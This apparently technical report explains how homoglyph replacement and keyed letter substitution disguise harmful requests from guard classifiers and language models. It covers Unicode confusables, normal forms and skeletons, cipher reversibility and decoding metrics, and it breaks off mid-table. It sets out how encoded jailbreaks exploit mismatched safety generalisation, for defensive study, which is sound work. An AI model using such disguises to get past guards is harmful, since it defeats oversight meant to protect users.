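# Homoglyphs and Keyed Letter Substitution as Disguises for Harmful Text: How Exactly They Reverse and How Well Language Models Read Them

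## What encoded text is and who has to read it

Encoded text is text in which a writer has replaced the characters according to a rule. People have done this for privacy, fraud and amusement since long before computers, and a manuscript from around 850 explains how to break one common kind. This report covers two kinds. In homoglyph replacement, the writer swaps a letter for a different character that looks the same, such as a Cyrillic а for a Latin a, as in some fake web addresses. In keyed letter substitution, the writer replaces every letter with another according to a table called the key. Both have become a concern in AI safety because a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, can sometimes read a message that the filter screening its input cannot.

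### One sentence in three forms

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all modern software follows, assigns each character a number called its code point. The Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* defines a code point as any integer from 0 to 10FFFF in hexadecimal, which allows a little over 1.1 million values, many of them not yet assigned to a character. By convention the number follows the letters "U+", so capital A is U+0041, as Mozilla's *Code point* shows. Readers see glyphs on the screen, not these numbers. A glyph is a shape supplied by the font, and a font can draw two code points with the same shape. The Unicode Consortium calls characters that look similar or identical "confusable"; the everyday name for them is homoglyphs.

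The table shows a harmless sentence plain, with look-alike characters and under a letter substitution.

| Form | Text | Code points of the first word |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Tea is at four. | U+0054, U+0065, U+0061 |
| With homoglyphs | Tеа is аt fоur. | U+0054, U+0435, U+0430 |
| Under a letter substitution | Whd lv dw irxu. | U+0057, U+0068, U+0064 |

In the middle row Cyrillic characters stand in for the e, both a's and the o. Most fonts draw the first two rows almost identically, yet a program that compares code points finds four differences in fifteen characters, and a simple search for "Tea" finds nothing. (Unicode's security standard has a remedy for comparing such strings, the skeleton.)

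The bottom row uses a key that moves every letter three places along the alphabet, turning the plaintext "Tea is at four." into the ciphertext "Whd lv dw irxu." The letters are all ordinary Latin ones, so the code points look unremarkable and only the spelling disguises the text. *Revisiting Unicity Distance* (2024), a mathematical treatment of these ciphers, notes that a substitution changes the names of the letters but never which positions hold the same letter. In this example, both a's become d's.

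Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are often pieces of words. The model therefore does not receive glyphs, and it usually does not receive single characters either. An unfamiliar string usually takes more tokens than a familiar one. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Mismatched-Generalization*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) counted an average of about 96 tokens for their plain texts and 238 for the same texts after a three-place letter shift, which leaves the number of characters unchanged.

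### Jailbreaks, guards and the three readers

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests. A user may try to get around these limits with a jailbreak, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as a direct prompting attack meant to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs. Because this training sometimes fails, many developers also add a guard, a separate classifier that inspects requests, answers or both and blocks the harmful ones. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) formally defines a guard as a function G that takes a request q and a response s and returns two labels, one for the harmfulness of each.

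Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known guard model. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), its first version is a fine-tuned copy of Llama-2-7B, a fairly small language model, and it scores both user prompts and AI responses against a fixed list of risks. Such guards are easy to update and to add to an existing system, but they have limits even on undisguised text. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that fixed categories and finite sets of labelled examples limit what a guard can catch, and that a lenient threshold lets harmful text through while a strict one blocks harmless text. Strange spelling makes the task harder still for a guard that already has trouble with nuance or with other languages.

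A disguised request therefore has up to three readers, where a reader is anything that takes in the text and acts on it: a person, perhaps a moderator going through logs, the guard, and the model. They may recover different amounts of the text. A person reads the homoglyph sentence at once, usually without noticing anything odd, while a filter that matches words by code point fails on it. With the substitution, the person can't read the text either, at least until they decode it by hand. How much a guard or a model recovers in either case depends on its training and tokeniser, and has to be measured.

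For a disguise to cause harm, three conditions must hold together:

- the guard misses the request;
- the model recovers what it asks for;
- the model then gives a usable answer.

A model may decode a request perfectly and still refuse it. It may also comply after a poor decoding and produce an answer to some other question. A guard that inspects answers gets a second chance, since an answer can give away what the request concealed. In terms of probability,

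P(harm) = P(missed) × P(recovered, given missed) × P(usable answer, given missed and recovered).

As an invented example, if a guard misses half of the disguised requests, the model decodes 80% of those, and 5% of the decoded requests get a usable answer, then 2% of all the requests end in harm. A study of decoding accuracy measures only the second of these three rates. If the model decodes 80% of requests, the share that end in harm could be almost anything up to 80%, depending on how many the guard stops and what the model does after decoding the rest.

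The word "given" in the formula matters because the guard's failures may correlate with the model's, as NIST warns of systems that detect harmful text. If neither can read a text, the shared weakness does no damage because the model can't act on the request. If both can read it but fail to treat it as harmful, having learned from similar examples, the guard adds very little protection. For encoded text, the worry is a guard that can read less than the model, which is quite possible when the guard is smaller.

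### Mismatched generalisation

The leading explanation of why a model might answer a request in code that it would refuse in plain English comes from *Jailbroken* (2023), which proposed two ways in which safety training fails. The first is a conflict between a model's safety goals and its other abilities, such as following instructions. The second, mismatched generalisation, occurs when safety training does not carry over to a kind of text that the model can handle.

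Let C be the set of all forms of text a model can read, and S the set of forms in which its safety training takes effect. The hypothesis is that S leaves out part of C, and that disguised requests succeed when they fall in that part. Text outside C is no threat, since the model cannot make sense of it. The way developers build models gives some reason to expect a gap. In NIST's outline of a typical training process, a model first learns from large quantities of raw internet text, which includes ciphers, odd spellings and mixed alphabets, and then from much smaller collections of prompts and model answers that people have written or compared. The model therefore learns to read from a broader range of text than it learns to refuse from.

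On this view, making models more capable does not by itself solve the problem. Each new form of text that a model learns to read enlarges C, and unless S grows too, a disguise that was useless against last year's model may start to work. *Jailbroken* therefore argues against relying on scale alone and calls for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. This requirement applies equally to guards and to training.

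A model might refuse a request because of what it means, in which case the unusual spelling should stop mattering once the model has worked out the meaning. If refusal always worked this way, S would expand along with C and the gap would close by itself. Only testing can show how far this happens. The original tests used GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which newer models have long since replaced, so they are good evidence that the gap existed in those systems but weak evidence about its size today. Later studies, several of which Maskey and colleagues list, have found that encoded requests also get past the safeguards of other models.

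The hypothesis also affects how to interpret a decoding score. Maskey and colleagues treat a low score as a sign of resistance, because a model that cannot decode a request cannot act on it. That is reasonable for the model answering the request, though the protection lasts only until someone trains a better one. For a guard, a low score is a weakness, because the guard may miss harmful text that it cannot decode.

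### Exact reversal and measured recovery

Two questions about encoded text are easy to run together. The first is whether the original can be computed from the encoded form at all. An encoding is invertible if there is a decoding rule such that

decode(encode(x)) = x for every x.

Exact reversibility is a property of the mapping, so it can be proved or refuted without running a model. It must hold for every text, and a single exception refutes it. Suppose a key turns both a and e into x. Then "bat" and "bet" both become "bxt", and no rule can recover the original word from "bxt" alone. The three-place shift gives each letter its own substitute, so anyone with the key can reverse it. Whether homoglyph replacement is exactly reversible depends on which characters the original text may contain.

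Recovery is what a particular reader manages to reconstruct, so it has to be measured by testing. Maskey and colleagues set the model the goal of producing something close to the original from an encrypted text. A reader may fail to recover text even when the encoding is invertible. Anyone with the key can exactly decode AES, a modern encryption standard, but all six language models in their comparison, which date from 2024 and had no key, scored 0.00 on exact recovery of AES text. A reader can also recover text when the encoding is not invertible. Most people who read "thx bxt slxpt upsidx down" will get "bat" from the context, even though the encoding replaces both a and e with x and so permanently loses the difference between them.

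With the key, "Whd lv dw irxu." has exactly one plaintext, "Tea is at four." Without the key, a reader who knows only that each letter stands for some other letter must rely on the pattern of repeated letters. "Tea is at work." has the same pattern, because t and a each occur twice, in the same places, and no other letter repeats. Each sentence therefore has a key that turns it into this ciphertext. *Revisiting Unicity Distance* calls a decipherment unique when all the compatible readings amount to the same plaintext and ambiguous otherwise. This one is ambiguous, so a model that answered "work" would have made no error of reasoning. Longer messages leave fewer alternative readings.

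### Scoring a recovery

Researchers use several measures of recovery, which can give very different scores for the same output. The strictest is exact match, the share of messages that a reader recovers without a single wrong character, so each message counts as 1 or 0.

Levenshtein similarity gives partial credit. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer text gives a number between 0 and 1, and subtracting that number from 1 gives the similarity. The formula that Maskey and colleagues print omits the subtraction and so gives a distance, but their text and scores treat higher values as better.

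Symbol error rate, the usual measure in research on programs that solve ciphers, is the share of characters the program gets wrong. *ALICE* (2025), which presents a neural network for substitution ciphers, counts spaces and punctuation even though its ciphers leave them unchanged. Counting them lowers the rate, so three wrong letters in "Tea is at four." give an error rate of 20% over its fifteen characters but 27% over its eleven letters.

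The following table scores three possible recoveries of the example sentence, comparing characters position by position for the symbol error rate.

| Recovered text | Exact match | Levenshtein distance | Levenshtein similarity | Symbol error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea is at four. | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Tea is at work. | 0 | 3 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Ta is at four. | 0 | 1 | 0.93 | 93% |

In the last row, a single dropped letter shifts everything after it by one place, so fourteen of the fifteen positions no longer agree. Levenshtein distance counts the same slip as one edit. *Can Sequence-to-Sequence Models Crack Substitution Ciphers?* (2020) notes that the symbol error rate equals an edit-based rate when the two texts have equal lengths. The errors must also all be replacements, since a text that loses one letter and gains another further on keeps its length even though the letters in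 between have shifted. Programs built to solve ciphers often return one letter for each letter they receive, so the symbol error rate works well for them. Levenshtein similarity is safer for chatbots, which may skip or add words.

Neither measure tracks meaning very closely. In tests by Maskey and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro turned "Success is the sum of small efforts" into "uvwxyz is the sum of small efforts". The two differ by six edits in 35 characters, so the output scored 0.83 for similarity even though it lost the subject of the sentence. In another case, a sentence about the discovery of CRISPR-Cas9, a tool for editing genes, became one about the construction of "blue box9" and still scored 0.70. Maskey and colleagues consider partial-credit scores more relevant to safety than exact match because a model can act on a request it has only partly decoded. They have a point, but the missing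 part may be the word that mattered. Low scores are also misleading. No model recovered any AES text exactly, yet average similarities were still between 0.19 and 0.22 when the prompt included worked examples, so a score of 0.2 on another cipher is no sign that a model has read any of it.

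## Look-alike characters and how far the replacement can be undone

A program with a suitable table can often restore text disguised with homoglyphs exactly. This works only if each look-alike stands for a single letter and the original text contained no look-alikes. Ordinary English easily meets these conditions, but text that mixes alphabets may not, because of how Unicode assigns code points.

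### Why Unicode has look-alikes

Latin, Greek and Cyrillic are related alphabets, and many of their letters have the same shape. Unicode gives each alphabet its own code points so that programs can distinguish these letters. For example, capital B looks the same in all three, but its lower-case form is b in Latin, β in Greek and в in Cyrillic. If they shared one code point for B, a program converting text to lower case could not determine the right form from the character alone. Unicode calls a writing system a "script", so these look-alikes are cross-script homoglyphs. IANA's *cross script homoglyphs 01*, a table from the body that keeps the internet's registries, lists Latin a (U+0061) as identical to Cyrillic а (U+0430).

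Compatibility variants are styled or reshaped versions of a character that Unicode already has, such as the fullwidth Ａ (U+FF21) or the mathematical bold 𝐇. Unicode added them largely to match older character sets and to support mathematical notation, as Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, a study of watermarks that a program hides in text by swapping in look-alikes. Some older East Asian character sets, for instance, had both a narrow and a wide A. If Unicode had only one, a file converted to Unicode and back would have lost the difference.

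Unicode's database records which ordinary character each compatibility variant corresponds to. It doesn't link Cyrillic а to Latin a in this way, because neither is a version of the other. A program can therefore convert compatibility variants back to ordinary characters with standard Unicode tools, but it needs a separate table for cross-script homoglyphs.

Spaces have look-alikes too. In April 2025 the education company Rumi reported that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, were inserting narrow no-break spaces (U+202F) in long answers. Nemecek and colleagues recount that some people took these for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI called them a side effect of training. An odd character is therefore weak evidence of deliberate disguise. Look-alikes also occur within a single script and among the ordinary digits, such as capital I, small l and the digit 1 in many fonts.

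### What the normal forms change

Normalisation rewrites text so that equivalent characters get one standard form. Unicode defines four such forms:

- NFD splits characters into their parts. It turns é (U+00E9) into a plain e followed by a combining accent (U+0301), and puts multiple accents on one letter into a fixed order.
- NFC does the same and then joins the parts again where a combined character exists, so both spellings of é end up as U+00E9.
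- NFKD splits characters as NFD does and also replaces each compatibility variant with the ordinary character or characters behind it.
- NFKC does what NFKD does and then joins the parts again.

The K in NFKC stands for compatibility. Under NFKC, a fullwidth Ａ becomes A, the single-character ligature ﬁ becomes the two letters fi, and a superscript digit becomes a normal one. This last change can change the meaning, since 10² becomes 102. The table shows how NFC and NFKC treat five characters, along with each character's substitute in the confusables table, the list of look-alikes that Unicode's security standard uses to compute skeletons.

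| Character | After NFC | After NFKC | In the confusables table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic а (U+0430) | unchanged | unchanged | a |
| Bold 𝐈 (U+1D408) | unchanged | I | l |
| Long s, ſ (U+017F) | unchanged | s | f |
| œ (U+0153) | unchanged | unchanged | o followed by e |
| Digit 1 (U+0031) | unchanged | unchanged | l |

NFC leaves almost all look-alikes unchanged. The kelvin sign (U+212A) is one of the few exceptions, and NFC turns it into an ordinary K.

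Neither normal form can turn Cyrillic а into Latin a. A normal form replaces a character only if Unicode's database lists a decomposition for it, and U+0430 has none. The joining step may combine the letter with a following accent, but the result is an accented Cyrillic letter.

Nemecek and colleagues tested NFKC on all the look-alikes they collected. It removed 96% of the pairs made up of a character and its compatibility variant, but left 93% of the cross-script pairs. It missed the other 4% of compatibility pairs because their Python library used Unicode 14 data and did not recognise variants that Unicode added later.

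### How the skeleton works

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, defines a separate procedure for comparing strings that look alike. The procedure computes a skeleton for each string in four steps, and two strings are confusable if their skeletons are the same. One of the standard's examples is the English word "scope" and the all-Cyrillic string "ѕсоре".

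1. Decompose the string by converting it to NFD. Neither string contains an accented letter, so nothing changes.
2. Delete the characters that Unicode classes as default ignorable, which normally have no visible shape. There are none here, but if someone had put a zero-width space (U+200B) in the middle of the word, it would disappear at this point.
3. Replace every character with its prototype from the confusables table. A prototype is the character, or short sequence of characters, that represents a whole group of look-alikes. A character without an entry is its own prototype.
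4. Decompose the result again, because a prototype may itself have parts.

The third step does all the work in this example.

| Latin letter | Cyrillic letter | Prototype of both |
|---|---|---|
| s (U+0073) | ѕ (U+0455) | s |
| c (U+0063) | с (U+0441) | c |
| o (U+006F) | о (U+043E) | o |
| p (U+0070) | р (U+0440) | p |
| e (U+0065) | е (U+0435) | e |

Both skeletons are "scope", so the strings are confusable even though they share no code points. The Unicode Consortium calls the result of these four steps the internal skeleton. Computing the full skeleton starts with putting the characters in the order a screen would display them, which matters for Hebrew, Arabic and other right-to-left text. The internal and full skeletons are the same for English or Russian.

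The current version of the standard is 18.0.0, dated 27 August 2026, and the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Data (Confusables and Identifiers)* (2026) marks the accompanying data files as final. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the software developer paultendo counted about 6,565 entries in version 16.0 of the table. The current number may well differ, since the Unicode Consortium (2026) announced in May that version 18.0 would significantly revise the data.

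People compiled the table partly by hand. Contributors ran programs over many fonts to find characters with identical glyphs, and volunteers, including native speakers of various languages, sent in more lists. The editors then dropped pairs that always looked different at common sizes. The table therefore records judgements about particular fonts, and the Unicode Consortium acknowledges that confusability is a matter of degree.

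### Idempotent but not one-to-one

A procedure is idempotent if applying it a second time changes nothing. Writing K(X) for the internal skeleton of a string X, this means

K(K(X)) = K(X) for every X.

The proof relies on three properties of the data: every prototype character is its own prototype, no prototype character is ignorable, and decomposing a prototype gives only prototype characters. After one pass, the string therefore consists of fully decomposed prototype characters. On the second pass, the first step has nothing to decompose and the second step has nothing to delete. The third step maps each character to itself, so the fourth has nothing to do and the string doesn't change.

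For prototypes to map to themselves, the table has to map each character to the end of its chain of resemblances. Coptic ⲥ looks like the Greek symbol ϲ, which looks like Latin c, so the table maps ⲥ straight to c. Before version 7.0, production errors broke idempotence in some cases. Idempotence can also fail for the full skeleton, because a Hebrew word reversed by one pass may return to its original order after a second. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), the 17.0 edition, still gave the idempotence rule for the full skeleton, and the 18.0 edition restricts it to the internal skeleton.

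A mapping without this property can be dangerous. In *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, paultendo describes how attackers took over Spotify accounts in 2013. An attacker registered a name in small raised capitals, ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ. Spotify's software turned it into "BIGBIRD" on the first pass and "bigbird" on the second, so a password reset for the attacker's account applied to the real "bigbird" account.

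The skeleton is not one-to-one, since different inputs can give the same output. The digit 1 has the prototype l, and l is its own prototype, so

K("1") = K("l") = "l".

"Circ1e" and "Circle" have the same skeleton, so the skeleton alone isn't enough to recover the original exactly. The key that turned both a and e into x had the same problem.

Idempotence alone makes a procedure K irreversible if K changes even one text. If K changes X, then X and K(X) are different texts, but both give the same output because K(K(X)) = K(X). The input therefore cannot be recovered from that output alone. This applies to the skeleton and to all four normal forms.

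Further collisions affect ordinary English letters. The table maps capital I to l, as paultendo reports, so the name "Al" and the abbreviation "AI" share a skeleton. Older editions also map m to the two letters rn, so "modem" and "modern" both become "rnodern". The table can catch this pair because an entry can end in several characters, as the one for œ does. In his threat model, paultendo puts the resemblance of rn to m outside the table's scope because its entries start from single characters, but expanding the m avoids that limit. Version 18.0 revised the table, so anyone relying on a particular entry should check the current file.

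Deleting ignorable characters also loses information. In Persian, a zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) stops two neighbouring letters from connecting. In one of the Unicode Consortium's examples, the same six letters mean "names of" without this character and "a letter" with it. Persian readers see two different words, but the second step of the algorithm makes them identical.

### A tool for comparison

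These losses do little harm if skeletons are used only to compare strings. A website checking whether a new username looks too much like an existing one can compare their skeletons without showing them to anyone. The Unicode Consortium compares a skeleton to a hash code, a short value that programs compute from data to compare it or look it up. It says that skeletons are not for display and warns against using the mappings to normalise identifiers such as usernames. One reason is that prototypes can come from any script, so the skeleton of a normal word may mix several scripts. Another is that the table changes between versions, so a stored skeleton may no longer match a newly computed one.

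The method also treats resemblance as transitive, because it tests whether skeletons are equal. If X is confusable with Y and Y with Z, then X is confusable with Z, even if X and Z don't look alike. For example, the dotless ı and the ordinary i look different on their own but the same under an acute accent, which replaces the dot, so the table treats them as equivalent everywhere. The Consortium accepts such oddities because measuring how close each pair of characters looks would need much more data and computing time.

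With the older entry for m, the skeleton of "Item 1" is "ltern l". A person could probably work out the original, but as a decoder for English, the procedure has damaged a text that contained no disguise.

### When a decoder restores the exact original

A purpose-built decoder can do better by changing only characters that don't belong in the original. Let P be the set of characters the plaintext may contain, and H the set of look-alikes the writer may insert. The decoder has a table d that gives one source letter d(h) for each h in H. The writer may replace any number of letters, replacing each chosen letter c with a look-alike h for which d(h) = c. The decoder replaces every h with d(h) and leaves everything else alone.

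If P and H have no character in common, then decode(encode(x)) = x for every plaintext x. A letter the writer left unchanged is in P and therefore not in H, so the decoder leaves it unchanged too. Where the writer replaced c with h, the decoder replaces h with d(h), which is c. The decoder therefore recovers the whole text without a key, whichever letters the writer chose to replace.

A small table can turn Cyrillic а, е, о, р and с into Latin a, e, o, p and c. Applied to the disguised sentence "Tеа is аt fоur.", it replaces four characters and returns exactly "Tea is at four." The plaintext had only Latin letters, spaces and a full stop, so the decoder could not wrongly change anything.

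Suppose the plaintext is "The Russian for dew is роса." and the writer disguises only the o in "for". The decoder repairs "for" but also changes the genuine Russian word, producing "The Russian for dew is poca." Four of the 28 characters are wrong, so the Levenshtein similarity is 0.86 even though the sentence has lost the Russian word it was meant to give. If the word were сок, the Russian for "juice", the decoder would return two Latin letters followed by a Cyrillic one, because its table has no entry for к. The original word did not mix scripts.

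A better table would not help here, because someone could have started from the Latin letters "poca" and disguised all four, which gives exactly the same code points as the untouched Russian word. The two plaintexts then have the same encoded form, and a reader can only guess between them from context, as with "thx bxt slxpt". This would not happen if the writer always swapped in both directions, turning every Latin a into a Cyrillic а and every Cyrillic а into a Latin a. That swap is a keyed letter substitution, and repeating it restores the original text.

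Reversal also fails when one look-alike can stand for two letters. The Unicode Consortium gives "сігсӀе" as a Cyrillic look-alike of "circle", with the letter Ӏ (U+04C0) in place of the l. The same letter looks just as much like a capital I. If a writer uses it for both, "Ask AӀ" could be a disguised "Ask AI" or "Ask Al", and even the surrounding words may not be enough to tell which. A table with one entry for Ӏ gets one of them wrong. Nemecek and colleagues had the same problem with their watermarks. Their detector needs the original text as well as the key, because the replaced character can't be identified from the look-alike alone.

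Finally, the decoder can undo only the replacements listed in its table. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo drew characters in various fonts and compared the images using a standard similarity measure. Of 426,509 pairs not in the Unicode table, 793 scored at least 0.7, his threshold for a strong resemblance. A different threshold would give a different number, and image scores can't replace tests with people. Still, a decoder that relies on the Unicode table alone will probably miss some look-alikes.

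The conditions are not hard to meet for English. If the plaintext contains only ASCII, the 128 characters that include the basic Latin letters, digits and common punctuation, the decoder can leave those alone and convert only characters outside that range. Each converted character must still stand for only one source letter, but the decoder will never turn a genuine 1 into an l. A multilingual service can't assume that the plaintext is ASCII, because its users have good reasons to write in Cyrillic, Greek or Persian.

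### Thirty-one characters with two answers

A decoder could take its source letters from the confusables table or from NFKC, but the two don't always match. Using Unicode 16.0 data, paultendo found 31 characters that the table maps to one Latin letter and NFKC maps to a different letter or a digit.

| Characters | Number | Confusables table | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long s (ſ) | 1 | f | s |
| Special forms of capital I | 16 | l | I |
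| Special forms of the digit 0 | 7 | o | 0 |
| Special forms of the digit 1 | 7 | l | 1 |

The long s (ſ) is an old form of s, common in eighteenth-century printing, that looks much like an f. The confusables table groups characters by appearance, so it maps ſ to f, while NFKC groups them by identity and maps it to s. NFKC is better here for restoring words, because the confusables table would turn "teſt" into "teft".

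The difference affects comparisons too. NFKC turns the username "ſteve" into "steve", which reveals a clash with an existing user of that name. The skeleton is "fteve", so comparing skeletons misses the clash. In a survey of twelve systems that check for look-alikes, paultendo found none that applied NFKC and then fed its output into the look-up. Five used NFD, one used NFC, four did not normalise, and two kept NFKC and the look-up as separate stages. He has submitted his findings to the Unicode Consortium, which had not adopted them when he wrote.

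Not all of the 31 disagreements matter in practice. NFKC turns the bold 𝐈 into a plain I, which the confusables table maps to l, so a program that applies NFKC and then computes a skeleton ends with l, just as it would without NFKC. The special forms of the digit 1 also end as l either way. For the capital I, the results differ when a program converts the text to lower case between the two steps, as paultendo's does, because I then becomes i. The long s gives different results even without lowercasing.

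When a guard normalises its input, the designer therefore has to decide which mapping to use and in what order.

### How many disguises a word has

A word can have a very large number of encodings. If the character at position i has kᵢ possible forms, counting the original character as one of them, then a word of n characters has

N = k₁ × k₂ × … × kₙ

forms. Suppose each letter of "scope" can stay Latin or become its Cyrillic twin. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 forms, one of which is the plain word, so there are 31 disguises. A single extra choice for one letter would raise the total to 48.

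Nemecek and colleagues compiled the possible substitutions from Unicode 17.0 data. They found 2,245 skeleton classes, each a group of characters that share a skeleton, and four kinds of substitution pair:

| Kind of pair | Number |
|---|---|
| Cross-script | 36,066 |
| Compatibility | 2,645 |
| Whitespace | 600 |
| Other look-alikes | 28,145 |

These add up to 67,456 pairs, far more than the entries in the confusables table. This is partly because the table needs only one entry to link a character to its prototype, while any member of a class can replace any other. A class of n characters gives n × (n − 1) pairs if each direction counts separately. The whitespace figure fits this rule, since Unicode has 25 whitespace characters and 25 × 24 = 600. The counts leave out 1,207 code points that resemble only a sequence of several characters, because a writer cannot swap these one for one.

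The number of pairs is a poor measure of how much choice a writer has, because a pair for a common letter can be used more often than a pair for a rare one. Nemecek and colleagues therefore weighted the choices by how often each character occurs in real text and measured the result in bits. A character with k forms carries log₂ k bits, so two forms make one bit and four forms make two. The table below shows how many forms five characters of average text would have, based on their averages for English.

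| Substitutes included | Bits per character | Forms of five average characters |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.78 | about 16 million |
| Cross-script twins of letters only | 1.99 | about 1,000 |
| Only those the standard allows in identifiers | 1.42 | about 140 |

The top row includes many substitutes that a reader would notice, such as wide or heavily styled letters. It also counts spaces, which have more substitutes than most letters. Compatibility variants form few pairs, but they provide most of the choice in English because they cover the common Latin letters and digits so thoroughly. Other scripts offer much less choice. Khmer has only 0.57 bits per character, so a five-character string can be written in about seven ways.

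A filter that listed every disguised spelling of a forbidden word would soon need an impractical number of entries. A decoder avoids this problem by looking up each character separately. With a suitable table, it can undo any of the 16 million forms of a five-character string in five look-ups.

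## Keyed letter substitution with and without the key

A look-alike character resembles the letter it replaces, so a decoder needs only a public table. In a keyed letter substitution, the replacement depends on the key, so d may stand for a in one message and for f in the next. A reader without the key has to rely on the regularities of the language, which usually determine the original text once a message is a few dozen letters long.

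### A key and its inverse

The key of a simple substitution cipher is a permutation of the alphabet, an arrangement in which every letter appears exactly once. Write π(x) for the substitute of the letter x. To encode a message, the writer replaces each letter x with π(x). No two letters share a substitute, so each ciphertext letter c comes from exactly one plaintext letter, π⁻¹(c). The rule π⁻¹ is the inverse permutation, and

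π⁻¹(π(x)) = x for every letter x.

Applying the inverse to each letter therefore restores the whole message, whatever its length. Hauer, Choi and colleagues (2025) call this step trivial in *Dorabella Cipher as Musical Inspiration*, a study of a cipher that nobody has solved. The mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), made it part of his definition of a cipher that every key must have a unique inverse. One of his examples is this key, shown in two halves:

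| | |
|---|---|
| Plaintext letter, A to M | A B C D E F G H I J K L M |
| Substitute | X G U A C D T B F H R S L |
| Plaintext letter, N to Z | N O P Q R S T U V W X Y Z |
| Substitute | M Q V Y Z W I E J O K N P |

It turns "Tea is at four." into "Icx fw xi dqez." T becomes I, e becomes c and a becomes x, while the spaces, the full stop and the capital stay as they were. To decode, a reader can find each ciphertext letter among the substitutes and read off the letter above it. Sorting the same pairs by substitute gives the inverse key:

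| | |
|---|---|
| Ciphertext letter, A to M | A B C D E F G H I J K L M |
| Plaintext letter | D H E F U I B J T V X M N |
| Ciphertext letter, N to Z | N O P Q R S T U V W X Y Z |
| Plaintext letter | Y W Z O K L G C P S A Q R |

Here I decodes to T, c to e and x to a. The direction matters, because encoding "dqez" again gives "aycp" instead of "four". A few keys are their own inverse. Atbash, which swaps a with z, b with y and so on, turns the sentence into "Gvz rh zg ulfi.", and applying it again restores the original.

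### Where exactness fails in practice

The proof covers only the 26 letters. Many cipher programs convert a message to capitals before encoding it, and the key can't restore the original capitalisation. "ICX FW XI DQEZ." decodes to "TEA IS AT FOUR.", but each of the eleven letters could have been a capital or a small letter, so 2¹¹ = 2,048 differently capitalised originals share this ciphertext. Readers can usually put the capitals back, though "polish" and "Polish" are different words. Removing spaces also loses information, since "NOWHERE" may have been "now here", and so does stripping accents, which makes "résumé" and "resume" the same. To avoid this, a program can leave such characters unchanged or add them to the alphabet. A permutation of 52 characters, with capitals and small letters as separate entries, has an inverse just as a permutation of 26 does.

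A table in which two letters share a substitute is not a permutation and has no inverse. Some ciphers accepted this for convenience. The Playfair cipher, which encodes letters in pairs, uses a grid of 25 letters, and in the version that Shannon describes, the writer replaces J with I, so "Jan" comes back as "Ian". Collisions also happen by accident when someone picks each substitute at random without crossing off the ones already used. Only about one in 15 billion of the 26²⁶ tables this can produce is a permutation. If a and e share a substitute, a message containing k of these letters has 2ᵏ possible originals, so "Tea is at four." has eight.

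A copying error in the encoded text spoils only the letter where it occurs. If a clerk misreads the q in "dqez" as a g, the decoder turns "dgez" into "fbur" instead of "four". A person would guess the intended word, but the decoder cannot detect the error, because "dgez" is also the correct encoding of "fbur". A mistake in the key is worse, since every occurrence of the affected letter comes out wrong.

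### How many keys there are

In a general substitution, the first letter can take any of 26 substitutes, the second any of the remaining 25, and so on. The number of keys is therefore

26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 = 26! ≈ 4.03 × 10²⁶.

Cryptographers often state the base-2 logarithm of this number instead. When all keys are equally likely, the logarithm equals the key entropy, H(K), which measures in bits how uncertain an outsider is about the key.

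| Cipher | Rule | Keys | Key entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atbash | Reverse the alphabet | 1 | 0 bits |
| Caesar | Move every letter the same number of places | 26 | 4.7 bits |
| General substitution | Use any permutation | about 4 × 10²⁶ | 88.4 bits |

The 26 Caesar keys include a shift of zero, which changes nothing. Atbash has a single key, so anyone who knows the method can read the message. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the method, partly because uncertainty about the method can be treated as part of the key. A reader who suspects either Atbash or a Caesar shift has only 27 possibilities to try.

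Two related ciphers do not use one permutation throughout. The Vigenère cipher changes the shift from letter to letter according to a keyword. In Shannon's example, the keyword GAH turns NOWISTHE into TODOSANE by shifting successive letters 6, 0 and 7 places, then repeating. The first O in the ciphertext stands for O and the second for I. A reader with the keyword can subtract the shifts to recover the text exactly, but a single dropped letter misaligns the shifts for everything after it. A keyword of d letters gives 26ᵈ possible keys.

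A homophonic cipher has several substitutes for a letter, often numbers, and the writer chooses among them. Giving common letters more substitutes hides how common they are. The cipher is exactly reversible as long as no substitute stands for two letters, and the same condition applies to look-alikes.

### The unicity distance

A reader without the key can look for one that turns the ciphertext into sensible text, but several keys may do so, as with the readings "four" and "work" of the example sentence. Shannon's unicity distance is the expected length of ciphertext at which only one key still yields sensible text. His formula is

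U = H(K) / D,

where D is the redundancy of the language, in bits per letter.

Redundancy measures how predictable the text is. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent of one another, each would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits of information. English is much more predictable than that, since u nearly always follows q and most strings of letters never occur. A common estimate is that each letter of English carries about 1.5 bits. The difference of about 3.2 bits is the redundancy. *Revisiting Unicity Distance* sets out the counting argument that leads from there to the formula:

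1. There are about 2^(4.7N) strings of N letters, and about 2^(1.5N) of them are sensible English. A string picked at random is therefore sensible with probability 2^(−3.2N).
2. Assume that decoding with a wrong key gives what amounts to a random string. There are 2^H(K) − 1 wrong keys, so the expected number that still give sensible text is about 2^(H(K) − 3.2N). Cryptographers call these spurious keys.
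3. This number falls to 1 when 3.2N = H(K), that is, when N = H(K)/3.2.

For a general substitution, 88.4/3.2 comes to about 28 letters. For a Caesar shift, 4.7/3.2 is about 1.5, so the formula asks for fewer than two letters. Every additional letter divides the expected number of spurious keys by about nine, which makes the change quite abrupt:

| Letters of ciphertext | Expected spurious keys, general substitution |
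|---|---|
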